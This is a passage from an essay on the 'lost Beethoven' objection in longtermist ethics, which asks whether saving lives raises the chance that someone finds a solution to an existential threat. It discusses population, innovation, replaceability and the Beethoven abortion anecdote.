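# Could anyone find the solution to an existential threat? The "lost Beethoven" objection and the prediction behind it

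## The dispute in outline

The lost Beethoven objection is the argument in ethics that a person who died might have been the only one who would ever have made some contribution, as perhaps only Beethoven would have written his symphonies. The contribution might have been a discovery that averts a catastrophe for all of humanity. The objection is part of a wider debate over how to weigh people alive now against small changes in the chance that humanity survives. "Lost Beethoven" is a label for this form of argument, and no author seems to have coined it.

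### A million lives against one chance in a million

The debate starts from a choice that the philosopher Kieran Setiya describes in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), his review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. You can either save a million people today or lower the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, but you can't do both.

Anyone who adds up well-being and weights it by probability has to take the cut in extinction risk and let the million die, even though saving them looks like the obvious choice. This is because extinction would prevent so many people from ever living. Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, at a tenth of its present population. That comes to 800 million people in each of ten thousand centuries, or 8 trillion people if each lives for a hundred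 years. One chance in a million of saving 8 trillion people amounts to 8 million lives saved on average.

Setiya presents this as a result of utilitarianism, the moral theory that we must bring about the greatest expected total of well-being, and he calls that theory "a radically counterintuitive moral view". He adds a harsher version, in which a utilitarian should also be willing to kill a million people for the same cut in risk, so long as the killing has no other adverse effects. The lost Beethoven dispute is about letting people die, which many more people are willing to consider, but the condition about other effects matters there too.

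Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) had made a similar comparison with larger numbers. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) lives of normal length. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times the million lives on the other side of the comparison. Bostrom's cut is a hundred times smaller than Setiya's but saves about twelve times as many expected lives, because he assumes over a thousand times as many future people. If one also counts space colonies and minds that run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives, and almost any cut in risk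 outweighs almost any number of people alive today.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's multiplication works only if the cut in risk is absolute and applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the whole billion years. An absolute cut is subtracted from the risk, so a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent is an absolute cut of ten percentage points, though a relative cut of half. Thorstad objects that a cut of this kind is enormous even when it sounds minute. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years, the risk in each century must fall to between one and two in a million, while many longtermists (people who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future) put the risk in this century at fifteen to twenty percent.

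Donors face a similar choice when they allocate money, although nobody has to weigh a million people against a small, precisely measured risk. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asks what could justify moving funds from the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, to work on existential risk, and imagines having to explain the move to a desperately poor person who may die because of it. Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. He also cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. If both estimates are right, bed nets cost about 36,000 times as much per life as asteroid detection did. At GiveWell's estimate, saving Setiya's million lives would cost five billion dollars,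 if the cost per life stayed the same at that scale.

### Three terms

An existential threat, following Bostrom's account of existential risk, is something that could cause humanity's "premature extinction" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An engineered disease that could kill everyone is an existential threat, but one that could kill half of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild is not. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if it killed nobody. To show why this category deserves separate treatment, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two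 wars was very much greater, because all of later history depends on the surviving one percent.

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing fifty trapped miners has an expected value of five lives, although the rescue will save either all fifty or nobody. Much of the unease about the trade comes from this all-or-nothing quality, because the million would certainly live, whereas the cut in risk will almost certainly turn out to have made no difference.

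A counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if a person lives and what would have happened without them. In the interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the idea informally when he imagines a donor looking back and saying that "the world went differently than it would have counterfactually". If a lifeguard pulls out a swimmer whom a second lifeguard would otherwise have saved, the rescue is real but the counterfactual difference is zero. If the second lifeguard had only a 90 percent chance of reaching the swimmer in time, the first lifeguard's expected counterfactual difference would be a tenth of a life. One could describe the lost Beethoven dispute as a disagreement over how large that fraction is when humanity needs saving.

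### The exchange in five moves

Two people disagree about the trade. One would cut the risk and the other would save the million. Their exchange runs like this:

1. The small cut in risk outweighs the million lives, because so many future lives depend on it.
2. The million may include someone who would find the solution to an existential threat, so saving them cuts the risk too.
3. If that person dies, someone else will find the solution.
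4. Perhaps nobody else would, as nobody else would have written Beethoven's symphonies.
5. Moves 3 and 4 are both forecasts.

The first argument in the exchange favours reducing the risk, and many critics challenge it directly. Thorstad disputes the arithmetic. Setiya doubts MacAskill's assumptions about the value of future people. Rethink Priorities explores contractualism, roughly the view that we must be able to justify what we do to each person it affects, and a contractualist may refuse to add up lives in this way. None of these criticisms depends on the "lost Beethoven" objection. The rest of the exchange is for people who grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the future matters as much as Bostrom thinks.

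Move 2 is the more-people argument, that saving many people raises the chance that someone finds the solution to an existential threat. It favours saving the million, using the opponent's own arithmetic. If a minute change in the risk of extinction is worth millions of lives, then so is a minute change that comes about through the people one saves. Bostrom himself wrote that saving a billion lives would have some indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", and that this effect is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit to the billion. People who make the more-people argument add that the effect would be to reduce the risk.

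They tend to do so informally. Under *Sophie's choice as a time traveler*, a post critical of longtermism on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter observes that the people whom global health work saves "could also work on x-risk" (existential risk), or could work on global health and so save others who work on existential risk. The post itself argues that saving one life in the past mattered a great deal because that person could go on to develop technologies that helped a much larger share of the population. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* proposes counting lives saved "together with all the ripple effects", meaning every indirect consequence, including faster development. The more-people argument doesn't need to count all of these effects. It also doesn't need a Beethoven, since a thousand competent people who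 each made a field slightly better would lower the risk. But the rest of the exchange follows from the version that depends on one person.

That version has three premises:

- Some existential threat has a solution that a person could discover.
- The million may include a finder, meaning a person who would discover a working solution before the deadline if they lived. The deadline is the time after which a solution no longer prevents the catastrophe.
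- Without the finder, nobody would discover a working solution before the deadline.

People who make the argument usually state the first two but not the last. They also seldom say how large the effect must be. On Setiya's figures, saving the million would have to lower the risk of extinction by seven-eighths as much as the rival option does for the two to be equally good.

Setiya's version with the killing assumes no other adverse effects, and Bostrom writes of reductions in "net" existential risk. If the one-in-a-million cut is already a net figure, it accounts for the chance that one of the dead would have found the solution, so the more-people argument adds nothing. The person who would save the million should then concede the imaginary case and argue about the real one. A donor who estimates how far an asteroid survey or a laboratory safety rule lowers the risk is estimating the effect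 of that project, and may not have counted what the people who go without bed nets would have done with their lives.

The answer in move 3 is the replaceability reply, which favours cutting the risk. Someone who gives this reply can accept that the million includes a finder, and even that this finder would have been the first to the solution, but they deny the last premise. They argue that other people are working on the problem, or will be, and that one of them will solve it, so the finder, like the first lifeguard, makes little or no counterfactual difference. That difference is zero if a replacement is certain to succeed, but only reduced if a replacement will probably succeed. The reply concerns only the instrumental value of a life, its worth through its effects on others. Someone can hold that a dead researcher was entirely replaceable as a researcher and that the death was still a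 terrible loss.

Move 4 is the lost Beethoven objection, which favours saving the million. Crease, in *The Newton-Beethoven analogy*, repeats an old remark, supposedly Einstein's, that the world would have had calculus without Newton or Leibniz but would never have had the C-Minor Symphony without Beethoven. Both sides can use this remark. The objector applies the second half to whatever would avert the catastrophe: some contributions can come from only one person, and the missing solution might be one of them. This claim is modest. The objector does not have to say who the irreplaceable person is, that such a person is likely to be among the million, or that most discoveries are like symphonies. The mere possibility is enough to start the objection, but how much it counts against a one-in-a-million cut in risk depends on numbers that the objector has not yet given.

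Both sides are making forecasts, which doesn't directly help either of them. The replaceability reply is a prediction that, without the finder, at least one other person would succeed before the deadline. The lost Beethoven objection is a prediction that everyone else would fail, or at least a claim that this has a probability worth worrying about. Crediting the finder with averting the catastrophe requires a view about what everyone else would have done, including people not yet born if the deadline is distant. The objector is therefore doing more than declining to assume that help will come, though the objection can sound that cautious. Someone who makes the same discovery a decade after the deadline counts as a failure, so the objector could be right even about a discovery that was bound to come eventually.

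Both sides are making a forecast, so each needs to offer some evidence about how often one person's contribution has had no substitute and, when there was one, how long it took to appear. Either side may be tempted to treat its own forecast as the default and leave the other to prove its case.

### Other long-term goals

The possibility of extinction gives the trade its enormous numbers, but the objection applies whenever somebody proposes to let people die for a long-term goal that human ingenuity might advance. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who care equally about all periods of time should try to improve the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become fixed during the coming century, as well as to prevent existential catastrophe. Suppose a foundation accepts this and moves its malaria funding into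 designing better institutions. A critic can answer that one of the children who now dies of malaria might have designed the institution that worked, or led the movement that got people to adopt it. The foundation can reply that other designers and leaders will come along, but the critic can then ask how it knows they will.

The same dispute would arise if the goal were a cure for ageing or the settlement of other planets, but the deadline would differ. A cure for ageing that arrived fifty years late would still be useful, though people would have died waiting for it. A way to stop an engineered pandemic might be useless if it came that late. This gives the person who would save the million a stronger reason to worry about losing a finder, and the person who would cut the risk a stronger reason to start now.

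## Does saving more people make a solution more likely?

The more-people argument gets from a saved life to a safer world in five steps:

1. If more people survive, there will be more people.
2. If there are more people, there will be more researchers.
3. More researchers will have more ideas.
4. Some of those ideas will help against an existential threat.
5. That help outweighs any danger that the extra people bring.

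Each step can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so a weak step reduces the argument's force without defeating it, but the reductions multiply. Suppose that saving a million people adds only half a million to the population, because families respond by having fewer children, and that these people are a tenth as likely as the average person to become researchers. The world then gains as many researchers as it would from 50,000 average people. Even if every step holds, the replaceability reply remains unanswered.

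### Fewer deaths, fewer births

Saving a child's life can add less than one person to the population, because parents who lose a child often have another, and parents who expect their children to live often plan for fewer. David Roodman, in *The Impact of Life-Saving Interventions on Fertility*, concludes that the size of this effect depends on how many children couples tend to have. Where women have about two children or fewer in their lifetimes, parents whose child is saved go on to have one fewer, and the population hardly grows. In places such as Niger and Mali, where few couples limit their families, he finds it more plausible that each life saved prevents between a third and a half of a birth on average. At that rate, saving a million children there would add between 500,000 and 670,000 people.

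Some critics suspect that saving lives could even shrink the population. Wilde and colleagues (2020) studied how deaths and births changed in sub-Saharan Africa as insecticide-treated mosquito nets spread from the mid-2000s. Fewer children died, and births rose for one to three years, but then the effect on births turned negative. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that women may have had the same number of children a little earlier. Still, a tiny lasting fall in births would cancel the gain. At $5 per net and $5,500 per life saved, it takes 1,100 nets to save one life. If each net protects two people, those nets cover about 1,100 girls and women, and one fewer birth among all of them would offset the life saved. Where women average 4.5 births, that is a fall of 0.02 percent, which no study of this kind could detect.

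The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Debate* (2025) that a shrinking population would be bad for humanity. He has also answered this worry about nets, pointing out that saving lives would reduce the population only if parents had more than one fewer birth for every child saved. Couples who want a certain number of children may skip the birth that would have replaced a dead child, but it is hard to see why they would skip two. He also doesn't think a bare possibility of harm should count for much when nobody can explain why the harm would be likely.

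This seems right, but it only shows that the population won't fall. The more-people argument works only if the population rises, and if Roodman is right, it will barely rise where families are already small. Saving a child there mostly changes who is alive, because the survivor takes the place of a brother or sister who would have been born later and might equally have found the solution. Someone who would save the million can still say that children who escape malaria grow up healthier and learn more, but that argument doesn't depend on there being more people.

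### People and ideas

The economist Julian Simon is the best-known defender of the claim that a larger population has more ideas because it contains more potential inventors. In *More people, more ideas*, Collins thinks Simon must be right at some level, since a hundred people will have more ideas than one, even with diminishing returns. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how many more ideas a larger population will have.

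Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the idea into a model and tested it on estimates of world population going back a million years. The model starts from the fact that inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. Once one person works out how to smelt iron, everybody can do it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *p* is the number of people and *g* is how productive each of them is at research. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population expands until the available technology can support no more people. Population therefore grows in step with technology, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, which makes it grow faster than exponentially.

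Until recently, the world's population generally grew faster as it got larger. From the year 1 to 1600, it grew by about 0.07 percent a year, starting from 170 million people. In the 1960s, when it was over three billion, it grew by 2 percent a year. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Since the 1960s, growth has slowed while population has kept rising, which he explains by saying that richer parents tend to have fewer children. The early figures are rough, though, and the correlation doesn't rule out some other cause that increased both population and its growth rate.

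Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is more persuasive. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Larger regions would have started with more people, so their technology should have advanced faster. By 1500, technology in the five regions ranked in exactly the order of their land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by Australia. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, no spear-throwers and no means of making fire, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer puts the chance of this order arising by luck at 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. But there are only five regions, and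 they differ in climate and soil as well as in size. He also admits that, with its simplest equation, the model predicts too few people in the Americas.

A further problem with using this history to defend life-saving is that, for most of the period, population grew because technology had improved, whereas a donor who saves a million lives adds people without improving technology first. More people on the same land have less income each, and poorer people may invent less. In Kremer's model, if landowners receive a third of output, extra people reduce total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Halving someone's income would have to make them less than an eighth as likely to invent anything. In a version of the model that includes capital, the chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. So extra people probably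 add ideas on balance, although Kremer also notes how little research some poor and populous countries have produced.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, in which the yearly addition to technology is *g* × *p* × *A*^φ. *A* is the existing level of technology, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people discover more. Kremer's simple model sets φ at 1. Jones thinks a value below 1 is more plausible. In that case, a constant population would keep adding to technology, but at an ever slower percentage rate, and keeping the rate steady would require a growing population.

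If the population shrinks, Jones's equation implies that technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology now grows by 1 percent a year and the population starts to fall by 1 percent a year. Kremer suggests a value of 2/5 for φ, based on modern growth rates. If *R* is the final level of technology divided by today's, then *R*^0.6 = 1 + 0.6 × (1% ÷ 1%) = 1.6, so *R* is about 2.2. Technology would slightly more than double and then almost stop improving.

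Such a decline may be coming. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025), the book that Chappell reviews, that births peaked in 2012 and that population will peak within a few decades and then plummet. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and on the present path the total will never reach 150 billion. Births per woman have fallen below 1.9 in twenty-six countries, and none of them has ever returned to the level that replaces the population. Chappell calls this "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". His claim assumes that today's birth rates will persist for many generations, which nobody can know. Even if he is right, saving lives is a weak remedy. A world of eight billion people that shrinks by 1 percent a year loses 80 million people in the first year, so saving a million would offset less than five days of the decline.

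Each researcher seems to be finding less over time. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that shows researchers becoming sharply less productive in a range of industries. Akileswaran, Mason and Mazumdar, who want people interested in scientific progress to pay more attention to growth in poor countries, conclude that the world needs more researchers to compensate. Both sides of the dispute over the million lives can use this finding. If ideas are getting harder to find, a large research effort matters more, but any one additional researcher is less likely to find the idea that humanity needs.

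### Lost Einsteins

In Kremer's simple model everyone is equally likely to invent something, but in reality the chance varies widely with childhood circumstances. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues studied this for the United States in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). They followed 1.2 million inventors, meaning people who had applied for or received a patent, and used tax records to find out what their parents earned. According to Brookings slides on the research (2017), 0.84 in every thousand children whose parents earned less than the median became inventors, compared with 8.3 in every thousand children of the richest 1 percent.

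Richer children might have more ability, or poorer children might prefer safer jobs. Bell and colleagues could partly test the first explanation because they had maths scores for some of the inventors from third grade, at about age eight. Children with high scores were much more likely to become inventors. But *Talent is everywhere, opportunity is not* (Our World in Data, 2019) reports that among the top-scoring 5 percent, those from high-income families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors as the rest. Growing up near inventors, or in a family of them, also made a big difference. Girls scored almost as well as boys, yet women make up only 18 percent of the inventors born in 1980.

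Bell and colleagues use the term "lost Einsteins" for children who had the ability to invent but not the opportunity. They estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as men from high-income families. That doesn't mean four times as many important inventions, since a patent can protect something trivial. The lost Einsteins are alive and doing something else, so for every potential inventor whom malaria kills there may be many others who survive and never invent anything.

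Agarwal and Gaule make a similar comparison between countries. They traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants can score up to 42 points on six hard problems, which gives a measure of teenage talent that is the same for every country. Agarwal and Gaule then looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much they had published and how often other mathematicians had cited them.

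Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and with 2.6 percent more publications. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as other people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. But contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced as much as those from rich countries, the whole group would have published 10 percent more and received 17 percent more citations.

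These figures don't show why the gap exists. Contestants from poor countries may train harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they may choose careers that pay better. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that these contestants were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible jobs in industry, but some may have done valuable work that nobody recorded. The estimate also depends on the assumption that new mathematicians add to the work of existing ones. Agarwal and Gaule note that after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian mathematicians who moved to the United States displaced some American ones because the number of jobs was limited. On the other hand, the figures cover only teenagers who had already reached an Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 64 percent of the gold medallists, so most of the loss may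 happen much earlier.

Akileswaran and his co-authors take these results to support the saying that talent is spread equally and opportunity is not. A commenter on their essay objects that Agarwal and Gaule compared people with equal scores, so their results can't show that high scorers are equally common everywhere. The commenter is right, but the more-people argument requires only that some of the people saved from malaria be capable of research and get the chance to do it, not that talent be spread equally.

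The share of people who work as researchers varies enough between countries to decide Setiya's choice. In 2010, according to UNESCO figures published by Our World in Data, there were 1,277 researchers per million people in the world, 3,734 per million in high-income countries and fewer than 30 per million in some poor ones. There were 8.8 million researchers in total. A million survivors who became researchers at the world's average rate would add one for every 6,900 of these. If, generously, the risk of extinction is 10 percent and 1 percent more researchers would remove 1 percent of it, those survivors would lower the risk by about 14 in a million, far more than the rival option would. At 30 researchers per million, the same number of survivors would lower it by only a third of one in a million, which is less than the seven-eighths of one in a million needed on Setiya's figures.

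The calculation is crude, and it leaves out the survivors' descendants and the years before a child can do research. But it suggests that opportunity limits discovery at least as much as survival does. A donor who wanted more people capable of finding a solution might therefore do better to fund schools or fellowships than mosquito nets. Akileswaran and his co-authors think that scholarships are too narrow to work at the scale needed, and that only economic growth will produce places where talented people can do research. They point to China, which filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, although its income per person was still about a fifth of the American level in 2021.

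### Helpful ideas and dangerous ones

Almost all of this evidence concerns ideas in general. Kremer infers the level of technology from the number of people it could support, Bell and colleagues count patents, and Agarwal and Gaule count papers in mathematics. These findings don't show that any of the additional ideas would help against an existential threat. The best reason to think some would is that useful ideas often come from research on something broader. Our World in Data gives the example of the germ theory of disease, which led to vaccines and clean water supplies, and which anyone trying to stop an engineered pandemic would rely on today. There are also threats that no discovery would remove. If governments know how to avoid a nuclear war but fail to do it, more researchers may not help.

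The same research can create new threats. In Kremer's model, a larger population invents more of everything, including weapons. And if the million may include someone who would find a solution, they may also include someone who would one day release an engineered disease. Anyone who argues that saving more people makes a solution more likely has to count both possibilities.

One reply is that the world is already rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety, so growth would shorten the dangerous period. Another is that the most dangerous technologies come from rich countries, so saving lives in poor ones will do little to speed up their development. I think the second reply weakens the argument it is meant to defend, because if the survivors are unlikely to work at the frontier of research, they are also unlikely to find the solution there. China's patents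 suggest that people in a developing country can reach the frontier fairly quickly, but then they can contribute to the dangers as well. So the argument depends on whether new ideas protect humanity more than they endanger it, which we can't determine from evidence that more people have more ideas.

Climate change is the danger people most often associate with a larger population. Spears and Geruso answer that the world has to stop emitting carbon within the next few decades, so a population decline that starts around 2080 will come too late to help. That is a good reason not to welcome depopulation, but it is a weaker defence of saving lives now, because the people saved today will be alive during those decades. A better defence is that very poor people emit very little carbon.

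### An estimate for mosquito nets

An effective altruist (someone who looks for the most effective ways to do good) has made a rough estimate of how mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would affect existential risk. Such a calculation needs many guesses. In this one, there are enough nets to save 2 percent of the country's 90 million people, or 1.8 million lives. The population would rise by only 1 percent, because families would respond by having fewer children. The economic benefits of the nets would permanently raise income per person by about 6 percent.

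The harm comes from carbon emissions. By 2050 each Congolese person might emit 0.13 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so 1 percent more people would emit about 120,000 tonnes a year, or 0.00033 percent of the world's 35 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and the same from nuclear war. If both risks rise in proportion to emissions, the extra people add about 1 in 150 million to the total risk.

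The benefit comes from lithium. The country might become the world's largest supplier and produce 40,000 tonnes a year, enough for four million electric cars. If half of these replaced petrol cars, twenty years of mining would avoid about 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A richer country would be more stable and easier for mining companies to work in, so the estimate assumes that the nets would raise lithium production by about 2 percent. It then halves the benefit in case the world does not need so much lithium. This leaves about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, against 0.12 million tonnes emitted, and a net cut in existential risk of 1 in 3.4 million.

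This comparison is mistaken because the 10 million tonnes accumulate over twenty years, while the 0.12 million tonnes are for a single year. Measured per year, the nets would avoid 0.5 million tonnes and add 0.12 million, and the cut in risk would shrink to about 1 in 46 million. The nets would still reduce risk overall, but only if one accepts the chain of guesses about lithium. The estimate took ten to fifteen hours to make and came with a warning that donors should not rely on it. Many people also doubt that climate change could be an existential threat. If they are right, both the harm and the benefit would be smaller.

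Even the original figure is too low to support the more-people argument. Cutting the risk by 1 in 3.4 million while saving 1.8 million lives works out to about a sixth of one in a million per million lives saved, and the argument holds only if the cut is seven-eighths of one in a million. The estimate also counts no benefit from new inventors, on the grounds that people with an income of $1,700 a year would add little to science. Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from mining, and it would be the same if the nets made the country richer without saving anyone.

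### Ripple effects

One can also defend life-saving without tracing each effect. Chappell thinks that people, on average, do more good than harm to others. He concludes that someone who cares about the far future should look for ripple effects that keep spreading from person to person. A healthy person in a reasonably functional society will probably work, teach, raise children and occasionally improve something, and the resulting growth can compound. He describes this as a broad and vague intuition that people are, in Simon's phrase, the ultimate resource.

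Critics reply that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to save lives today were also the best way to protect the distant future. If growth is the goal, they argue, a donor could promote it directly. Others doubt that the effects last, since the measured benefits of health programmes tend to fade over time. Chappell answers that a trial couldn't detect benefits that had spread to people outside it, and that it is hard to keep the population up by other means. He is right that a trial can miss such benefits, but a trial that misses them also provides no evidence that they exist.

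Chappell thinks global health work is a good way to reliably increase what humanity can do, but he expects projects aimed directly at existential risk to be better long shots at changing everything. He suspects that global health work would have a comparable chance of transforming the future only if it were combined with a search for "missing" geniuses. He doesn't claim that saving lives is the best way to reduce existential risk. His view is therefore less helpful to the person who would save the million than it first appears, because their opponent is comparing expected values, and a long shot can easily beat reliable growth on that measure.

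## The Beethoven story and whether art can be replaced

The hope that one child will turn out to matter more than almost anyone else is older than the debate about existential risk. It is best known from a story about abortion that most critics consider a very bad argument. The lost Beethoven objection looks similar, so it helps to know which of the story's faults it shares.

### The two doctors

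In the story, one doctor asks another's opinion about ending a pregnancy. The father had syphilis and the mother tuberculosis. Of their four children, the first was blind, the second died, the third was deaf and mute, and the fourth had tuberculosis. The second doctor says he would have ended the pregnancy, and the first replies that he would then have murdered Beethoven.

Jot101's *Maurice Baring quotations* gives this version. The novelist Enid Bagnold quoted it in *The Times* in 1962 and attributed it to the English Catholic writer Maurice Baring. RationalWiki's *Great Beethoven fallacy* lists Baring as one of the story's earlier users, but nobody seems to know who invented it. The British MP Norman St John-Stevas took it up later, and other opponents of abortion have told it about other famous people. The biologist Richard Dawkins attacked the story in *The God Delusion* (2006) and returned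 to it in *The Washington Post* in 2010, after the Christian organisation Focus on the Family made an advertisement with the American football player Tim Tebow and his mother, who had refused an abortion.

### What is wrong with the story

The family history is false. Tommi Uschanov, a reader of Jot101, points out that Beethoven was the third child, not the fifth. Both older children died in infancy, which was normal in the eighteenth century and was no sign of how the next child would fare. Beethoven's father was an alcoholic but, as far as anyone knows, did not have syphilis. His mother developed tuberculosis and died of it when he was sixteen. Critics of the story also disagree about his siblings. Dawkins calls Beethoven the eldest child, while RationalWiki counts one older sibling who died. Uschanov's higher count probably includes a child from the mother's earlier marriage. These errors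 barely weaken the argument, because someone could replace Beethoven with another genius whose parents were ill.

A more serious problem is that nothing connects the illnesses to the genius. Peter Medawar, who won the 1960 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and his wife, Jean Medawar, argued that unless a tubercular mother and a syphilitic father somehow make a musical genius more likely, an abortion is no more likely to deprive the world of a Beethoven than a couple's decision to abstain from sex. If anything, the illnesses lower the chance that the child will live long enough to compose. They are in the story to make the second doctor's answer sound sensible, so that the last line comes as a shock.

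The comparison with abstinence is a separate objection. If it is wrong to prevent a possible Beethoven, every couple who could have conceived a child and didn't has done something equally wrong. Dawkins concludes that, by this reasoning, a fertile woman would be guilty of something like murder each time she turned down an offer of sex.

Piippo (2010), in *Richard Dawkins's Illogical Attack on Tim Tebow*, replies that Dawkins commits the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is also true of its parts. On this view, a fertilised egg can be Beethoven but a sperm alone can't, so abortion ends the life of a particular individual and abstinence doesn't.

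This is a reasonable answer to the charge that abstinence would be murder, because abstinence has no victim. It doesn't answer the Medawars, who were writing about what the world loses, since abstinence would also have left the world without the Ninth Symphony. If a fertilised egg is a person, killing it is wrong regardless of whether it would have become a Beethoven. If it isn't a person, the only loss is the music, which abstinence would also have prevented.

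The million people in Setiya's choice are already alive, so their deaths would clearly have victims. The comparison with abstinence still applies to the more-people argument. If a death is bad partly because the person might have found the solution, then couples who decide against another child also deprive the world of someone who might have found it. Someone who would save the million can accept that this gives people a small reason to have children, which many other considerations can outweigh.

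The story can also be told about a tyrant. In RationalWiki's version, the mother has already lost three children, two of them to diphtheria, and the baby's father is her first cousin or half-uncle. An opponent of abortion advises her to have the baby, imagines that it will grow up to cure cancer, and then learns that the baby was Hitler. RationalWiki admits that this is not an argument for abortion. It concludes that there is no point in considering how a child will turn out, because nobody can predict it.

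That conclusion goes too far. An insurer can't predict which house will burn down but can still work out what to charge for fire cover. The chance of a tyrant cancels the chance of a Beethoven only if the two are about equally likely and would matter about equally. The tyrant, like the survivor who might one day release an engineered disease, is a reason to count the harm as well as the good.

The story's last fault is hindsight. The doctor has to give advice before the birth, when the child could turn out to be anybody, but the storyteller judges that advice after picking one of the most famous people who ever lived. A story about a man who threw away a lottery ticket that would have won ten million pounds is sad, but it doesn't show that lottery tickets are a good investment. To judge the doctor fairly, we would have to consider every pregnancy in which a doctor might give the same advice,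 and nearly all of those children would never become famous.

### What survives

The lottery also shows what is right about the story. Every ticket has the same expected value before the draw, so someone who burns a thousand tickets loses a thousand times that value, even if none of them would have won. Similarly, if people on average add something to the search for solutions, a million deaths reduce what humanity can expect to find. This claim is about the average effect of many lives, so it doesn't depend on a named genius or a sick mother. The existence of tyrants doesn't refute it, because the average already includes them.

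Some opponents of abortion argue that people are usually good, so ending pregnancies prevents more good people than bad ones from existing. RationalWiki objects that they treat this premise as self-evident and ignore the circumstances that make people good or bad. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Chappell's similar view. But we can look for evidence about whether people are good on average, whereas no doctor could have evidence that a particular embryo will grow up to write symphonies.

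The average could come from many small contributions, in which case no single person matters much, or from a few enormous ones. If nearly all of the value comes from a handful of exceptional people, that value depends on what would have happened without them. Even an exceptional person adds little to the average if somebody else would have done the same thing a year later. Beethoven is a good test because he seems about as hard to replace as anyone.

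### Two ways to replace something

A contribution is replaceable as a work if someone else would have produced the same thing, and replaceable in its role if something different would have served the same purpose. In Stephen Fry's novel *Making History*, somebody sends pills back in time that make Hitler's father sterile. Although nobody else could have been Hitler, a worse dictator comes to power in the novel and fills his role.

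A great work of art doesn't seem to be replaceable. Peter Medawar's book of essays *The Art of the Soluble* (1967) discusses why scientists care so much about priority, meaning who discovered something first. He is widely credited with remarking that Wagner could spend decades on the *Ring*, his cycle of four operas, without fearing that somebody else would write *Götterdämmerung*, the last of them, before he did. A scientist who spent that long on one problem would have good reason to worry that someone else would solve it first.

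But Wagner did have rivals for operagoers' attention. If he had never written the *Ring*, opera houses would have staged something else, and some of the audience would have been just as moved.

If Beethoven had died in infancy, nobody else would have written the Ninth Symphony, but nobody would have missed it either, because people can't miss music they have never heard of. Orchestras would have played other symphonies. Listeners would have had a different favourite, and some of them would have said that only its composer could have written it.

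### Timon of Athens and the double helix

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff drew a well-known contrast between art and science in his review of *The Double Helix*, James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Chargaff wrote that only Shakespeare could have written *Timon of Athens* and only Picasso could have painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*. But in science, with few exceptions, "What A does today, B or C or D could surely do tomorrow."

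The molecular biologist Gunther Stent was surprised to find that most of his scientific friends agreed with Chargaff. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, Stent (1972) argues that art and science do not differ so profoundly, and asks what people mean when they say that only Shakespeare could have written *Timon*.

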